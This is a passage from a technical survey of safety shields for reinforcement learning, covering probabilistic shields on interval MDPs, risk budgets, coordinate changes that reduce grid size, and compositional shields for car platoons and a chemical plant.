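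The engineer can also test single steps by drawing random states from the safe cells, taking a permitted action in each state and checking whether the system lands in a safe cell. This tests the part of the soundness proof that sampling makes uncertain, and it covers cells that ordinary runs seldom visit. The accuracy test on 100 million states in the 2023 paper was similar, but it counted every missed transition, including harmless ones.

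### Rare events in the environment

The choice of agent doesn't help a test find a danger that comes from an unlikely event in the environment. The safety game treats the car in front as an opponent, but a simulation draws its behaviour at random. A real driver always keeps braking in an emergency, but if the simulated car accelerates, keeps its speed or brakes with equal probability, the chance that it brakes ten times in a row from a given moment is 1 in 59,049.

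Budde and colleagues show that an unsound method can be badly wrong when events are rare. In their example, the average reward depends on an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They repeatedly estimated this average from sets of 500 runs, using the usual 95% confidence interval. The interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most sets did not include the rare outcome.

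A sound method avoids this error by giving a wide enough interval, but it can't supply the missing observations. If a failure occurs once in ten million runs, a test of a million runs has a 90% chance of missing it. A separate test that makes the rare event more frequent can show how the shield handles it. The failure rate in that test differs from the rate in normal use, so the engineer has to report the two results separately.

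### A checklist for safety claims

- How did the engineer find the transitions? Only sets that are certain to contain every reachable cell support a claim that failure is impossible.
- Does the system start in a safe cell, and what happens if it leaves the safe cells or the grid?
- How many runs did the test include, and how long was each? If none failed, 5.3 divided by the number of runs gives the upper limit at 99% confidence.
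- How many runs of that length will the system complete in use?
- Which agent chose the actions, and did it come close to the unsafe states?
- How often did the dangerous but unlikely events occur during the test?
- Did the engineer fix the number of runs in advance and report the shields that failed?
- Does a shield still exist with more sample points per cell?

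## Noise without limits and shields that bound the probability of failure

The safety game does not account for how likely each outcome is. This works when every disturbance has a limit, as the ball's loss of speed in a bounce does. Gaussian noise, the usual model for the sum of many small disturbances, has no limit, because its density becomes tiny far from the centre but never reaches zero.

Suppose a tank's level must stay in [0, 3). At each step the controller raises the level by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged, and then Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 shifts it. With cells of width 1, every action from every cell can take the level out of this range. The first round of the iteration therefore removes all three cells, and it would also remove every cell of a finer grid.

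Sampling can hide the problem. A few random draws may miss the large shifts and so produce a shield for this tank, but enough draws would include those shifts and leave no shield.

One workaround is to ignore noise above some cut-off, solve the ordinary game, and allow separately for the chance that the noise exceeds the cut-off. This works well if the noise is small compared with the room for error. The chance that noise exceeds five standard deviations at least once in 1,200 decisions is about 0.07%. The coarse grid for the tank, however, has a shield only if the cut-off is at most 1, which is two standard deviations. The noise exceeds that in 4.6% of steps, so the chance that it stays within the cut-off for 100 steps is below 1%.

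The alternative is to keep the probabilities and calculate how likely the system is to stay safe. This requires a time limit. Reed and Lahijanian point out in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) that a system with unbounded noise has no chance of staying in a bounded set forever. In the tank, even the best position leaves a 0.27% risk of failure at each step, so failure is certain over an unlimited number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the limit to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

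In *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2008), Abate and colleagues used dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step, to find the highest achievable probability that a hybrid system stays safe. Later work applies the same idea to a finite abstraction whose probabilities are only known to lie within intervals, as *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes* (2020) does for Euclidean MDPs.

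### From a grid to an interval MDP

An interval MDP has one state for each cell, plus one for everything outside the grid. For each cell *C*, action *a* and next cell *C*′, it stores two numbers:

- the lower bound, which is the smallest probability that *a* leads to *C*′ from any state in *C*
- the upper bound, which is the largest such probability.

Suppose the tank's level is in [1, 2) and the controller leaves it alone. From a level *s*, the probability of still being in [0, 3) after the noise is

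Φ((3 − *s*)/0.5) − Φ((0 − *s*)/0.5),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *z*. The best level is 1.5, in the middle, which gives Φ(3) − Φ(−3), or about 0.997. The worst levels are at the edges of the cell. At *s* = 1 the result is Φ(4) − Φ(−2), or about 0.977. The probability of staying safe for one step therefore lies between 0.977 and 0.997, depending on where in the cell the level is.

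The same calculation for each next cell gives all the bounds:

| Next cell | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1) | 0.023, from just below 2 | 0.477, from 1 |
| [1, 2) | 0.477, from 1 | 0.683, from 1.5 |
| [2, 3) | 0.023, from 1 | 0.477, from just below 2 |
| Outside the tank | 0.003, from 1.5 | 0.023, from 1 |

In this model an opponent, often called nature, picks the probabilities at each step. They must lie within the bounds and add up to 1. Nature can pick the true probabilities for any level in the cell, but also combinations that no level produces. For example, it may choose 0.25, 0.477, 0.25 and 0.023, where the last number is the probability of leaving the tank. However, a level is equally likely to move to either neighbouring cell only if it is at 1.5, and there the probability of leaving the tank is 0.003. The extra combinations make the result more cautious than necessary.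 *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) excludes some of them by also bounding the probability of reaching whole groups of cells.

For systems with simple Gaussian noise, a computer can calculate the bounds efficiently. When the noise distribution is unknown, engineers can estimate the bounds from data, as in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023).

Storing the bounds can be harder than computing them. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) notes that memory grows with the square of the number of cells, because the model needs bounds for every pair of cells. A grid of 1.43 million cells with two actions, like the ball's, would require about eight trillion numbers. Factored models, which treat the dimensions separately, need far fewer.

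### Computing the worst case

Robust value iteration computes, for each cell, a probability of staying safe that the controller can guarantee against nature. Let *V*ₙ(*C*) be this probability for the next *n* steps. *V*₀ is 1 for safe cells and 0 for unsafe ones. Unsafe cells keep the value 0, and for every other cell

*V*ₙ₊₁(*C*) = maxₐ minₚ Σ *p*(*C*′) · *V*ₙ(*C*′),

where the sum runs over all next cells *C*′. The controller picks the action *a* with the best result, knowing that nature will then pick the worst probabilities *p* that the bounds allow.

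Nature's choice looks expensive to compute. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, show that the number of extreme choices can grow exponentially with the number of next cells, and their formula gives almost 3.9 million for 21 cells. But the computer can find the worst choice without listing them:

1. Give each next cell its lower bound.
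2. Sort the next cells by *V*ₙ, lowest first.
3. Distribute the remaining probability in this order, filling each cell up to its upper bound before moving to the next, until the total is 1.

The safety game is the special case in which every possible transition has the probability interval [0, 1]. Nature can then put all the probability on the worst cell, so every value is 0 or 1.

Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, prove that the continuous system's true probability of meeting the specification lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that nature can produce. The reasoning is similar to that behind the soundness theorem for the game. Whatever the system's exact state, its true probabilities are among those that nature may choose, so nature's worst choice gives a probability of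 success no higher than the true one.

In the tank, the best action always brings the expected level into [1, 2). The controller raises a level in the bottom cell, lowers one in the top cell and leaves one in the middle cell alone. All three cells then have the same bounds and the same value. At each step, nature can give the outside at most 0.023, so the guaranteed probability for *n* steps is 0.977ⁿ. If nature is as kind as possible, the probability is 0.997ⁿ. With the unrounded numbers, this gives:

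| Steps | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

An interval 0.02 wide for one step grows to 0.66 after 100 steps. The true probability for this controller is about 0.43, because the level is sometimes near the edge of a cell and sometimes near the middle, while the worst-case calculation puts it at the edge at every step.

Smaller cells usually narrow the interval, but halving them doesn't help here. The expected level then lies in [1, 1.5) or [1.5, 2), and each of these still contains positions as good and as bad as before. The guarantee starts to improve with cells a quarter of the original width, because some of these cells no longer touch the bad positions. No grid can raise the guarantee above 0.76, the result for a controller that could return the level to exactly 1.5 every time.

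Reducing the noise helps far more. With a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same three cells guarantee a 99.7% probability of staying safe over 100 steps.

### Small risks that add up

Robust value iteration produces a single policy, with one action for each combination of cell and number of remaining steps. A shield should leave the agent a choice, which it can do simply by setting a risk limit ε and testing each action separately. Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if, after taking it, the agent could still keep the probability of failing within the time limit at or below ε.

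Their own example shows the weakness of this test. An agent makes four decisions, and the total probability of failure should be at most 0.1. At each decision it can take action A, which carries no risk, or action B, which fails one time in ten. B passes the test every time, because an agent that takes B now and A from then on fails with probability 0.1. An agent that takes B all four times fails with probability

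1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

Könighofer and colleagues consider three rules for an agent that has reached the second decision:

- Permit B, because the agent can still meet the limit from here.
- Permit B only if the agent did not use it at the first decision.
- Never permit B.

They choose the first rule. The second keeps the total risk within the limit, but they object that it is hard to compute and restricts the agent for risks it has already survived. The third works here, but in general it can block every action even when safe policies exist. Their choice is defensible if the limit describes the danger from the current moment onwards. But it doesn't guarantee that limit over the whole run, and someone who reads "at most a 10% risk of failure" is likely to expect that it does.

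The first probabilistic shields used a relative test instead, which blocks an action if its risk is too high compared with that of the safest available action. Heck and colleagues prove that this test has the same problem. For any setting of the test and any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the test permits a series of choices that no safe policy would make. One of their experiments used a model of device power management and a limit of 1%. A variant of the test that compares absolute differences in risk permitted every action of a reward-seeking agent, which then failed with probability 0.479.

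### Why no shield can permit every safe policy

For absolute safety, the most permissive shield blocks every unsafe policy and never interferes with a safe one. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both when the risk limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof needs only five states. The system moves to one of two states, left or right, each with probability 0.5. In both, the agent can choose between an action that is certain to be safe and one that is certain to fail. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. An agent that takes the failing action only on the left, or only on the right, fails half the time, which is within the limit, but an agent that takes it on both sides always fails.

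Suppose the system has moved left and the agent proposes the failing action. If the shield blocks it, it interferes with the agent that would have acted safely on the right. If the shield permits it, it must block the failing action on the right to stay within the limit, and so interferes with the agent that would have acted safely on the left. The correct decision depends on what the agent would have done in a state that this run never visits, and the shield can't observe that.

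A shield therefore cannot both guarantee safety and avoid interfering with safe policies. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic and a pessimistic shield. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the branches the run did not take. It adds up the extra risk of each choice along the run, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice. In the example with four decisions, the first B adds 0.1 and uses up the limit. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. In the five-state example, however, the failing action adds only 0.5 × 1 on either side. The shield permits it on both sides, and the agent always fails. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not guarantee safety.

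The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It keeps every agent's probability of failure within the limit, but in the experiments it was hardly more permissive than a shield that allows no risk.

Between these two are shields that the paper calls saturated. They are safe, and permitting any further policy would make them unsafe. The five-state example has one that permits the failing action only on the left, another that permits it only on the right, and others that divide the risk between the two sides. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that computes one completely. Instead they approach one step by step:

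1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take a choice that the agent has made or proposed, together with the history that led to it.
3. Compute the risk of the most dangerous policy that the shield would permit if it also permitted this choice.
4. Add the choice if this risk is within the limit, and otherwise leave it out.
5. Continue with the next choice.

The choices can come from a log or from the shielded agent itself. If they come from the agent, the shield must update only between runs. In the five-state example, a shield that updated immediately would permit the failing action on the left in runs that go left and on the right in runs that go right. The agent would then always fail, even though every version of the shield would be safe.

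The experiments used four models with up to 87,000 states and three kinds of agent. In a small corridor with a pit and slippery floor, a shield that allowed no risk permitted 2% of the reward-seeking agent's choices. The version that learns between runs permitted 20% with a risk limit of 10%, and 94% with a limit of 20%. For an agent that acted at random in one of the drone models, the same method gained almost nothing, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a history, so the choices the shield has added seldom come up again. A version that uses only the current state did better there, but in the corridor it was usually much stricter.

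These shields are fast enough for many uses, since the slowest handled about 700 decisions per second. But the method assumes exact probabilities, so to use it on a grid, an engineer would have to replace each probability of failure with its worst case over the intervals.

### Making the agent plan its risk

The impossibility proof assumes that the shield sees only the agent's current and past choices. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by asking the agent for more information. They add a risk budget *q* to the state, which starts at the limit for the whole run. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget *q*(*s*′) for every possible next state *s*′, subject to two conditions:

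- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current budget.
- No new budget is below the lowest risk achievable from that state. For an unsafe state, this is 1.

The first condition limits the total, and the second ensures that the agent can always keep to its budget. The paper proves that every policy that depends only on the state and the budget and obeys both conditions stays within the original limit.

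In the example with four decisions, action B leads to failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next decision, so the first condition becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *q*′ ≤ *q*.

With *q* = 0.1, the only solution is *q*′ = 0, so the agent can't use B again. A starting budget of 0.19 would leave 0.1 after the first B, enough for a second. In the five-state example, the agent has to divide its budget before the system moves. It can reserve 1 for the left and 0 for the right, or the reverse, but not 1 for both.

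The second condition requires an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk. Ordinary value iteration approaches that risk from below, so stopping it early underestimates the risk, and the guarantee fails. The paper uses versions of value iteration that also compute an upper bound.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models with sets of possible probabilities, which include interval MDPs. The new budgets must satisfy the first condition for the worst probabilities in the set. The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that the shield admits all policies that are safe in the worst case and no others.

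This comes closest to the most permissive shield of the safety game, but it makes the agent's task harder. On a grid with Gaussian noise, every cell is a possible next state, so a grid of a million cells would need a million new budgets at each decision unless a rule sets most of them. The method also can't compensate for wide intervals. Over 100 steps, the tank's worst-case risk is 0.90 even under the best policy, so the budget can't be lower than 0.90.

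A simpler method fixes the budgets in advance. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step its own risk budget and proves that the total risk stays within the overall limit if the budgets add up to no more than that limit. For a total of 10% over 100 steps, each step could have 0.1%. This takes little computation, but an agent can't save unused budget for later steps. In the example with four decisions, equal budgets of 2.5% would rule out B altogether.

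### Fixed sets of actions

A fixed table of permitted actions, like the shields for absolute safety, can also guarantee a risk limit if every policy that follows it stays within the limit. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) calls such a table a multi-strategy and proves that finding the least restrictive one is NP-hard. For the four decisions, the best table permits B at only one, because an agent permitted to choose B at two could do so both times and fail with probability 0.19.

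*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) computes these tables for interval MDPs using a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each of these variables records whether the table permits an action in a state, and the program maximises the number of permitted actions.

In the introductory example, a robot must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.65. It can take a fast action once or a slower one twice. If each probability is uncertain by ±0.1, the table permits only the fast action. If the uncertainty is ±0.05, it permits both. Narrower intervals therefore give the agent more freedom and a better guarantee.

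Across 12 test models, the tables permitted between 67% and almost 100% of the available actions in states with a choice, whereas a single policy uses 24% to 50%. Computing time depended more on a model's structure than on its size. A model with 113,036 states took 3.2 seconds, but a vehicle model with only 567 states took at least 43 minutes. The larger model was nearly deterministic, with about one transition per state. A grid with Gaussian noise has transitions between all its cells, so the method's performance on one is hard to predict from these times.

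### Attaching a set of inputs to each action

Riccardi and colleagues give the controller freedom in a different way. Their systems have continuous inputs, such as a steering angle or a motor force. The usual abstraction selects a few input values and treats each as one action, but they let each action stand for all inputs within a distance ε of a central value.

This changes only how they compute the bounds. The lower bound becomes the smallest probability over all states in the cell and all inputs in the set, and the upper bound becomes the largest. Robust value iteration then picks one action per cell as before. Because the bounds cover every input in the set, the guarantee holds whichever input the controller uses, even if it chooses a different one at every step.

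The researchers use this freedom to save energy and reach the goal more directly. At each step, an optimiser predicts the next few moves and picks the input from the permitted set that best serves these two aims. It predicts with a simplified model, but errors can only waste energy or make the route less direct. If the optimiser finds no solution, the guarantee still holds with any input from the set.

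They tested the method on three standard problems with Gaussian noise. The double integrator is a mass that a force pushes along a line. The mountain car has to drive up a hill, and the Dubins car moves on a plane by steering. In each case the system must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. A run ends at the goal, so the guarantee needs no time limit. The costs are averages over 100 simulated runs and combine the distance from the goal with the control effort:

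| Problem | Size of input set (ε) | Guaranteed probability | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0 | 0.999 | 141.2 |
| | 0.1 | 0.992 | 137.5 |
| | 0.3 | 0.892 | 136.8 |
| | 0.5 | 0.898 | 124.8 |
| Mountain car | 0 | 0.991 | 192.8 |
| | 0.1 | 0.987 | 91.0 |
| | 0.2 | 0.744 | 92.4 |
| Dubins car | 0 and 0 | 0.997 | 1,770.7 |
| | 0.15 and 0.3 | 0.992 | 1,729.7 |
| | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.121 | 1,909.2 |

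The Dubins car has two inputs, so it has two values of ε. A value of 0 means one fixed input per cell, as in the usual method.

The mountain car gains the most, with its cost falling by 53% and its guaranteed probability by less than half a percentage point. The double integrator's cost falls by 12%, but its guaranteed probability drops by 10 percentage points. The Dubins car's cost falls by only 2%. With exact bounds, a larger set of inputs could not improve the guarantee, so the slight rise in the double integrator's guarantee between 0.3 and 0.5 is probably a numerical error or a misprint.

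For the Dubins car, the guarantee hardly changes at first as ε increases, then drops from 0.992 to 0.121. The largest input set also raised the cost above that of the fixed inputs and increased the time to build the model from 31 seconds to 42 minutes. Riccardi and colleagues recommend choosing the largest ε before the drop, which an engineer can find only by building the model for several values of ε.

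The method suits systems whose inputs vary continuously. It doesn't help with the bouncing ball, where the player can only hit or not hit, and it can't permit two very different inputs in the same cell, such as steering left or right around an obstacle. On a laptop, the optimiser needed about 5 seconds per decision for the Dubins car and 7 for the mountain car, which is too slow for a system that must act several times a second. A trained agent that picks from the same sets would keep the guarantee and could decide much faster.

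## Reducing the number of cells

A grid-based method has to process every cell, whether it solves a safety game or bounds a probability, and the number of cells multiplies with each dimension. The ball's grid in the 2025 tool has 1,300 slices for velocity, 550 for height and 2 for the location, for a total of 1,430,000 cells. The number of simulations per cell also multiplies, since *n* sample points per dimension make *n*ᵏ points in *k* dimensions.

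The ball has only two continuous variables. The table below shows the effect of adding more, with 100 slices and 3 sample points per dimension. It assumes 10 microseconds per simulation, about the speed of the 2023 experiments on the ball.

| State variables | Cells | Simulations per action | Computing time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1 second |
| 4 | 100 million | 8.1 billion | 23 hours |
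| 6 | 1 trillion | 729 trillion | 230 years |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 trillion years |

Each extra variable multiplies the work by 300, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only one more variable in the same time. Larger cells mean fewer of them, but Brorholt and colleagues (2025) note that, for the ball, a coarser grid gives a less permissive shield, or one that permits no action anywhere.

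### Changing the coordinates

Large cells work badly when the grid lines cut across the system's motion. The oscillator from the section on the safety game circles an obstacle at a constant distance, yet on a grid of squares the game found no safe cells. In the 2024 paper with that example, Brorholt and colleagues solve the problem by describing each state by its angle θ and its distance *r* from the centre:

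*f*(*x*, *y*) = (atan2(*y*, *x*), √(*x*² + *y*²)), with the inverse *f*⁻¹(θ, *r*) = (*r* cos θ, *r* sin θ).

Here atan2(*y*, *x*) is the angle of the point (*x*, *y*). One control period reduces θ by 1.2 and leaves *r* unchanged. The disc-shaped obstacle becomes the strip of states with *r* below the disc's radius. No cell outside the strip can lead into it, so the game removes only the cells that touch the obstacle.

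In general, the engineer chooses a function *f* from the original state space *S* to a new space *T* and lays the grid over *T*. The model still describes motion in *S*, so finding the successors of a state *t* in *T* takes three steps:

1. Map *t* back to *S* with *f*⁻¹.
2. Apply the action there and follow the original model to the next decision.
3. Map the outcome to *T* with *f* and record its cell.

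As a formula, δ_T(*t*, *a*) = *f*(δ_S(*f*⁻¹(*t*), *a*)), where δ_S(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that action *a* can lead to from *s*. The formula works with sample points and with sets that enclose all outcomes. At run time, the shield computes *f*(*s*) for the current state *s*, looks up the cell containing *f*(*s*) and permits the actions listed for that cell.

The soundness proof hardly changes. Suppose *f*(*s*) lies in a safe cell and a permitted action takes the system from *s* to *s*′. Mapping *f*(*s*) back gives a set that includes *s*, so the computed outcomes include *s*′. The cell of *f*(*s*′) is therefore among the successors in the game, all of which are safe.

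The proof also requires that no unsafe state maps into a cell that counts as safe. The paper instead tests whether the cell lies within *f*(φ), the image of the safe states. The two conditions are equivalent if *f* is a bijection from *S* to *T*. But if a safe state and an unsafe state have the same image, the paper's test can accept the cell that contains it.

Brorholt and colleagues tried the method on three systems:

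| System | New coordinates | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Angle and distance | 176,400 → 27,300 | 2 min 41 s → 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | Angle and offset from a fitted curve | 900 → 400 | 0.51 s → 0.24 s |

The grid sizes were chosen by eye, so that the two shields for each system looked similar when plotted. Neither shield permits everything the other does, so the cell counts are only a rough comparison.

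The times for the ball exaggerate the gain. The 19 minutes come from the 2023 paper, where the grid had 3.6 million cells. At the speeds in that paper, 520,000 cells would take one to three minutes, which suggests a speedup of around 100 rather than nearly 900. The comparison in the 2025 paper is fairer because both versions run in the same tool. The ordinary grid took 218 seconds, and a grid of 1,300 cells for energy, velocity and location took 5 seconds. To use a mapping in the tool, the engineer adds a call to *f*⁻¹ just after each decision in the model and a call to *f* just before the next one.

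The satellite moves like the oscillator, but every 0.05 seconds its controller can also multiply the satellite's distance from the centre by 0.99 or 1.01. The satellite must avoid several disc-shaped obstacles and stay within a distance of 2 from the centre. On the original grid, the central obstacle made a wide ring of cells around it unsafe, although flying straight ahead there is harmless. In polar coordinates, the unsafe region fits this obstacle closely.

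The satellite still needs many more cells than the ball because it steers slowly. At a distance of 1, an outward step moves it by only 0.01. If the cells were 0.05 deep, a satellite at the inner edge of a cell would remain in that cell after the step. In the game, the environment could then start it from the inner edge again, so it might never get out of an obstacle's way.

### Why energy needs velocity and not height

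For a ball with a mass of one kilogram, the energy is

*E* = 9.81*p* + *v*²/2,

where *p* is the height and *v* the velocity. While the ball is in the air, *E* stays constant.

On a grid for height and velocity, the environment can lower the ball's energy at every decision by continuing from the lowest and slowest state in the current cell. Energies within a cell 0.02 wide in both dimensions differ by about 0.28 at 4.4 m/s, the average speed of a ball that just reaches 4 metres. Such a ball has an energy of 39 and stays in the air for 1.8 seconds, or 18 decisions. The environment can therefore remove up to 5 units per flight, on top of the real loss in the bounce. When energy is a dimension of the grid, the ball stays in the same energy interval for the whole flight, so these errors can't add up. The 2025 version uses energy intervals 4 units wide, which correspond to 41 centimetres of height.

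The shield also has to know whether the ball is high enough to hit, so it needs a second coordinate. Velocity works because energy and velocity together determine the height:

*p* = (*E* − *v*²/2)/9.81.

Energy and height, on the other hand, determine only the speed, not whether the ball is rising or falling. A ball 2 metres up with an energy of 60 moves at 9 m/s. If it is rising, it will reach 6.1 metres, where the player can hit it. If it is falling, it will land in 0.2 seconds. Both balls are in the same cell, so the environment can turn a rising ball into a falling one at any decision. The environment can keep the ball below 4 metres, losing up to 28% of its energy at each bounce, until the ball stops. A hit from above 4 metres only postpones this. Brorholt and colleagues report that a shield with these coordinates marks every cell as unsafe.

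Large cells need more sample points than small ones. With 3 points per dimension, the 1,300-cell grid has about 12,000 starting points per action, while the ordinary grid has almost 13 million. A sampled shield on the 1,300-cell grid could easily miss transitions. But using 100 points per dimension in each of 650 cells would require 6.5 million simulations per action, which would take only about a minute at the speed assumed above.

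### Finding a mapping without a conserved quantity

The satellite and the ball have quantities that stay constant when the controller does nothing, and the researchers knew them from physics. They knew of no useful one for the cart-pole, whose pole must stay within 0.2095 radians, or 12 degrees, of upright. Instead they derived a mapping from the approximate shape of the shield:

1. They divided the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω into 20 × 20 cells. Since the full game leaves no safe cells on this grid, they stopped after three rounds. The remaining cells were those from which the controller can stay safe for three steps.
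2. Near the upper edge of this region, only a push in one direction is safe, and near the lower edge only a push in the other. For each angle, they averaged the two boundaries.
3. They fitted a polynomial to the averages, *q*(θ) = −141.6953θ³ − 4.5508θ.
4. They replaced ω with *z* = ω − *q*(θ). The inverse is ω = *z* + *q*(θ).

The polynomial gives a suitable angular velocity for each angle. For example, if the pole leans by 0.1 radians, it should swing back at about 0.6 radians per second. *z* measures how far the pole's actual angular velocity is from this value. The boundaries are flatter in the new coordinates, and a grid of 20 × 20 cells now produces a shield.

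The time saved is tiny, because the ordinary shield took only half a second. The case is interesting because a grid too coarse for a shield still provided enough information for a better grid. But the researchers worked from plots, noticed that the boundaries were symmetric, and decided when to stop the game and what curve to fit. Nobody could read the boundaries off a plot for a system with six variables. The researchers plan to turn their steps into a general method.

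Even with a good mapping, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. If 25 slices per dimension were enough, as they were for the ball's energy, six variables would need 244 million cells and ten would need 95 trillion.

### Small cells only where they matter

Another way to save cells is to use small ones only near obstacles and along the edge of the safe region. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) does this with several grids over the same states. Each coarser grid doubles both the cell width and the control period. The period grows with the cells because otherwise the system would often still be in the same large cell at the next decision.

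The computation starts from the set of all states that satisfy the safety property and repeats three steps:

1. On the coarsest grid, keep each cell with an action that is certain to lead back into the current set.
2. Move to the next finer grid and examine only the regions that no coarser cell has covered. Continue down to the finest grid.
3. Combine everything kept into a new set, and start again unless nothing has changed.

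The method is called lazy because it computes a cell's transitions only when it first examines that cell. An earlier method finished the game on one grid before moving to a finer one, so it could use large cells only where they led to other large safe cells. The new method can also use large cells that lead to clusters of small ones. On a test system that circles among obstacles, large cells covered almost the whole safe region, and the new method ran twice as fast as the earlier one. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) extends the approach to tasks in which the system must reach a goal.

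The longer periods are a drawback for a shield because an agent in a large cell has to keep its action for longer. The saving is also limited in high dimensions. The boundary of a six-dimensional region is five-dimensional, so with 100 slices per dimension it can pass through about 100⁵, or ten billion, of the smallest cells.

### Splitting the system among agents

When several agents share a system, each agent adds variables. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compute a small shield for each agent instead of one large shield for all of them.

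The main example is a platoon of cars, numbered from back to front. The front car drives at random, and an agent drives each of the others. Once a second, every agent chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². It observes its own car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse. Two cars that collide stop permanently. All gaps must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

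Since speeds change in steps of 2 m/s, a car that starts at an even speed has 16 possible speeds. With gaps in whole metres, one agent can observe about 51,000 situations. Three cars together have 164 million possible states, and ten cars have about 6 × 10³².

Only the car at the back can have a shield that covers just the gap in front of it. No such shield exists for the other agents, because every other car is an opponent in their safety games, including the one behind. That car can ram the agent and leave it at a standstill, and the car ahead can then reverse into it or drive more than 200 metres away. Letting the agent see the gap behind doesn't help, because it still can't prevent the ramming.

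Human drivers deal with this by trusting the driver behind to brake. Assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for verifying programs with several components, makes such trust precise. Each agent *i* gets a safety property φᵢ that it must guarantee, and it may rely only on the guarantees of agents with lower numbers:

1. Car 1, at the back, gets a shield that keeps its gap safe whatever the other cars do.
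2. The game for car 2 leaves out all behaviour in which car 1 breaks its guarantee. Car 1 can no longer ram car 2, so a shield for car 2 exists.
3. The game for car 3 relies on cars 1 and 2, and so on up the platoon.

The proof follows the same order. Car 1 satisfies its guarantee without assuming anything. Suppose that all agents before agent *i* satisfy theirs. The game for agent *i* includes every behaviour that the most permissive shield for those guarantees allows. The agents' actual shields allow no more than that, and removing behaviour from a safe system cannot make it unsafe, so agent *i* also satisfies its guarantee.

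The order prevents circular arguments. If two cars at a crossing each assumed that the other would give way, both shields would let them drive on, and they would crash.

When an agent sees only part of the state, the method counts an observation as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe. Suppose that two agents each choose 0 or 1 and see only their own number, and that only a pair of ones is unsafe. If both shields allowed 1 because it is sometimes safe, the agents could reach the unsafe pair. Under the method's rule, both shields forbid 1.

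For comparison, the researchers tried to compute one shared shield for a platoon of three cars, two of them with agents. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete and on pace to take more than 16 days. When they lowered the largest permitted gap from 200 to 50 metres, the shared shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds.

With the full 200 metres, computing one local shield took 6.5 seconds. The agents all have the same kind of view and the same task, so this shield works for all nine agents in a platoon of ten cars. Longer platoons need no further computation.

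Local shields also work without communication between the cars, but they may forbid combinations of actions that are safe only if the cars coordinate. A shared shield could permit those combinations.

### A chemical plant and the choice of guarantees

The second case study has a less regular structure. Ten production units, each with its own tank, pass material to one another and finally to two consumers, whose demand varies over time. Each unit has an agent that opens or closes its three inflows every half second but cannot stop its outflows. The agent observes only its own tank's level and a shared timer. No tank may reach 50 litres, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty.

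Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier delivers less than its consumer may demand. It also depends on other units, but the original safety property allows those to run empty. The researchers therefore strengthened the property to require every tank to stay between 0 and 50 litres. Units 1 to 3 can guarantee this without help, units 4 and 5 rely on those three, and so on down the network. Two types of shield are enough, one for units with a single outflow and one for units with two. Computing them took less than a second in total.

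In both studies, the researchers supplied the agents' guarantees and their order by hand. They call finding the guarantees "an art", though they found natural choices in both cases. If a guarantee is too weak, the next agent may have no shield, as happened with the original property in the plant, but if it is too strong, the agent that has to give it may have none. The researchers suggest that a program could search for guarantees by trial and error, for example with a genetic algorithm.

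Some systems have no suitable order because the agents depend on one another in a circle. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a soundness theorem for circular guarantees. Its method solves one game covering all the guarantees and derives each agent's local shield from the solution. The ordered method needs only a separate, smaller game for each agent.

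The case studies used models with finitely many states, and Brorholt and colleagues leave continuous systems to future work. A grid with complete transitions is also a finite model, so their proof should apply to it. If the transitions are sampled, the proof would have the same gap as for a single agent.

### Training the agents one at a time

The same idea can simplify learning. In cascading learning, the agents train one after another, and each trained agent's policy stays fixed while the next one learns. The dependencies between agents must not form a cycle. One agent depends on a second if the second agent's choices affect what the first is likely to observe.

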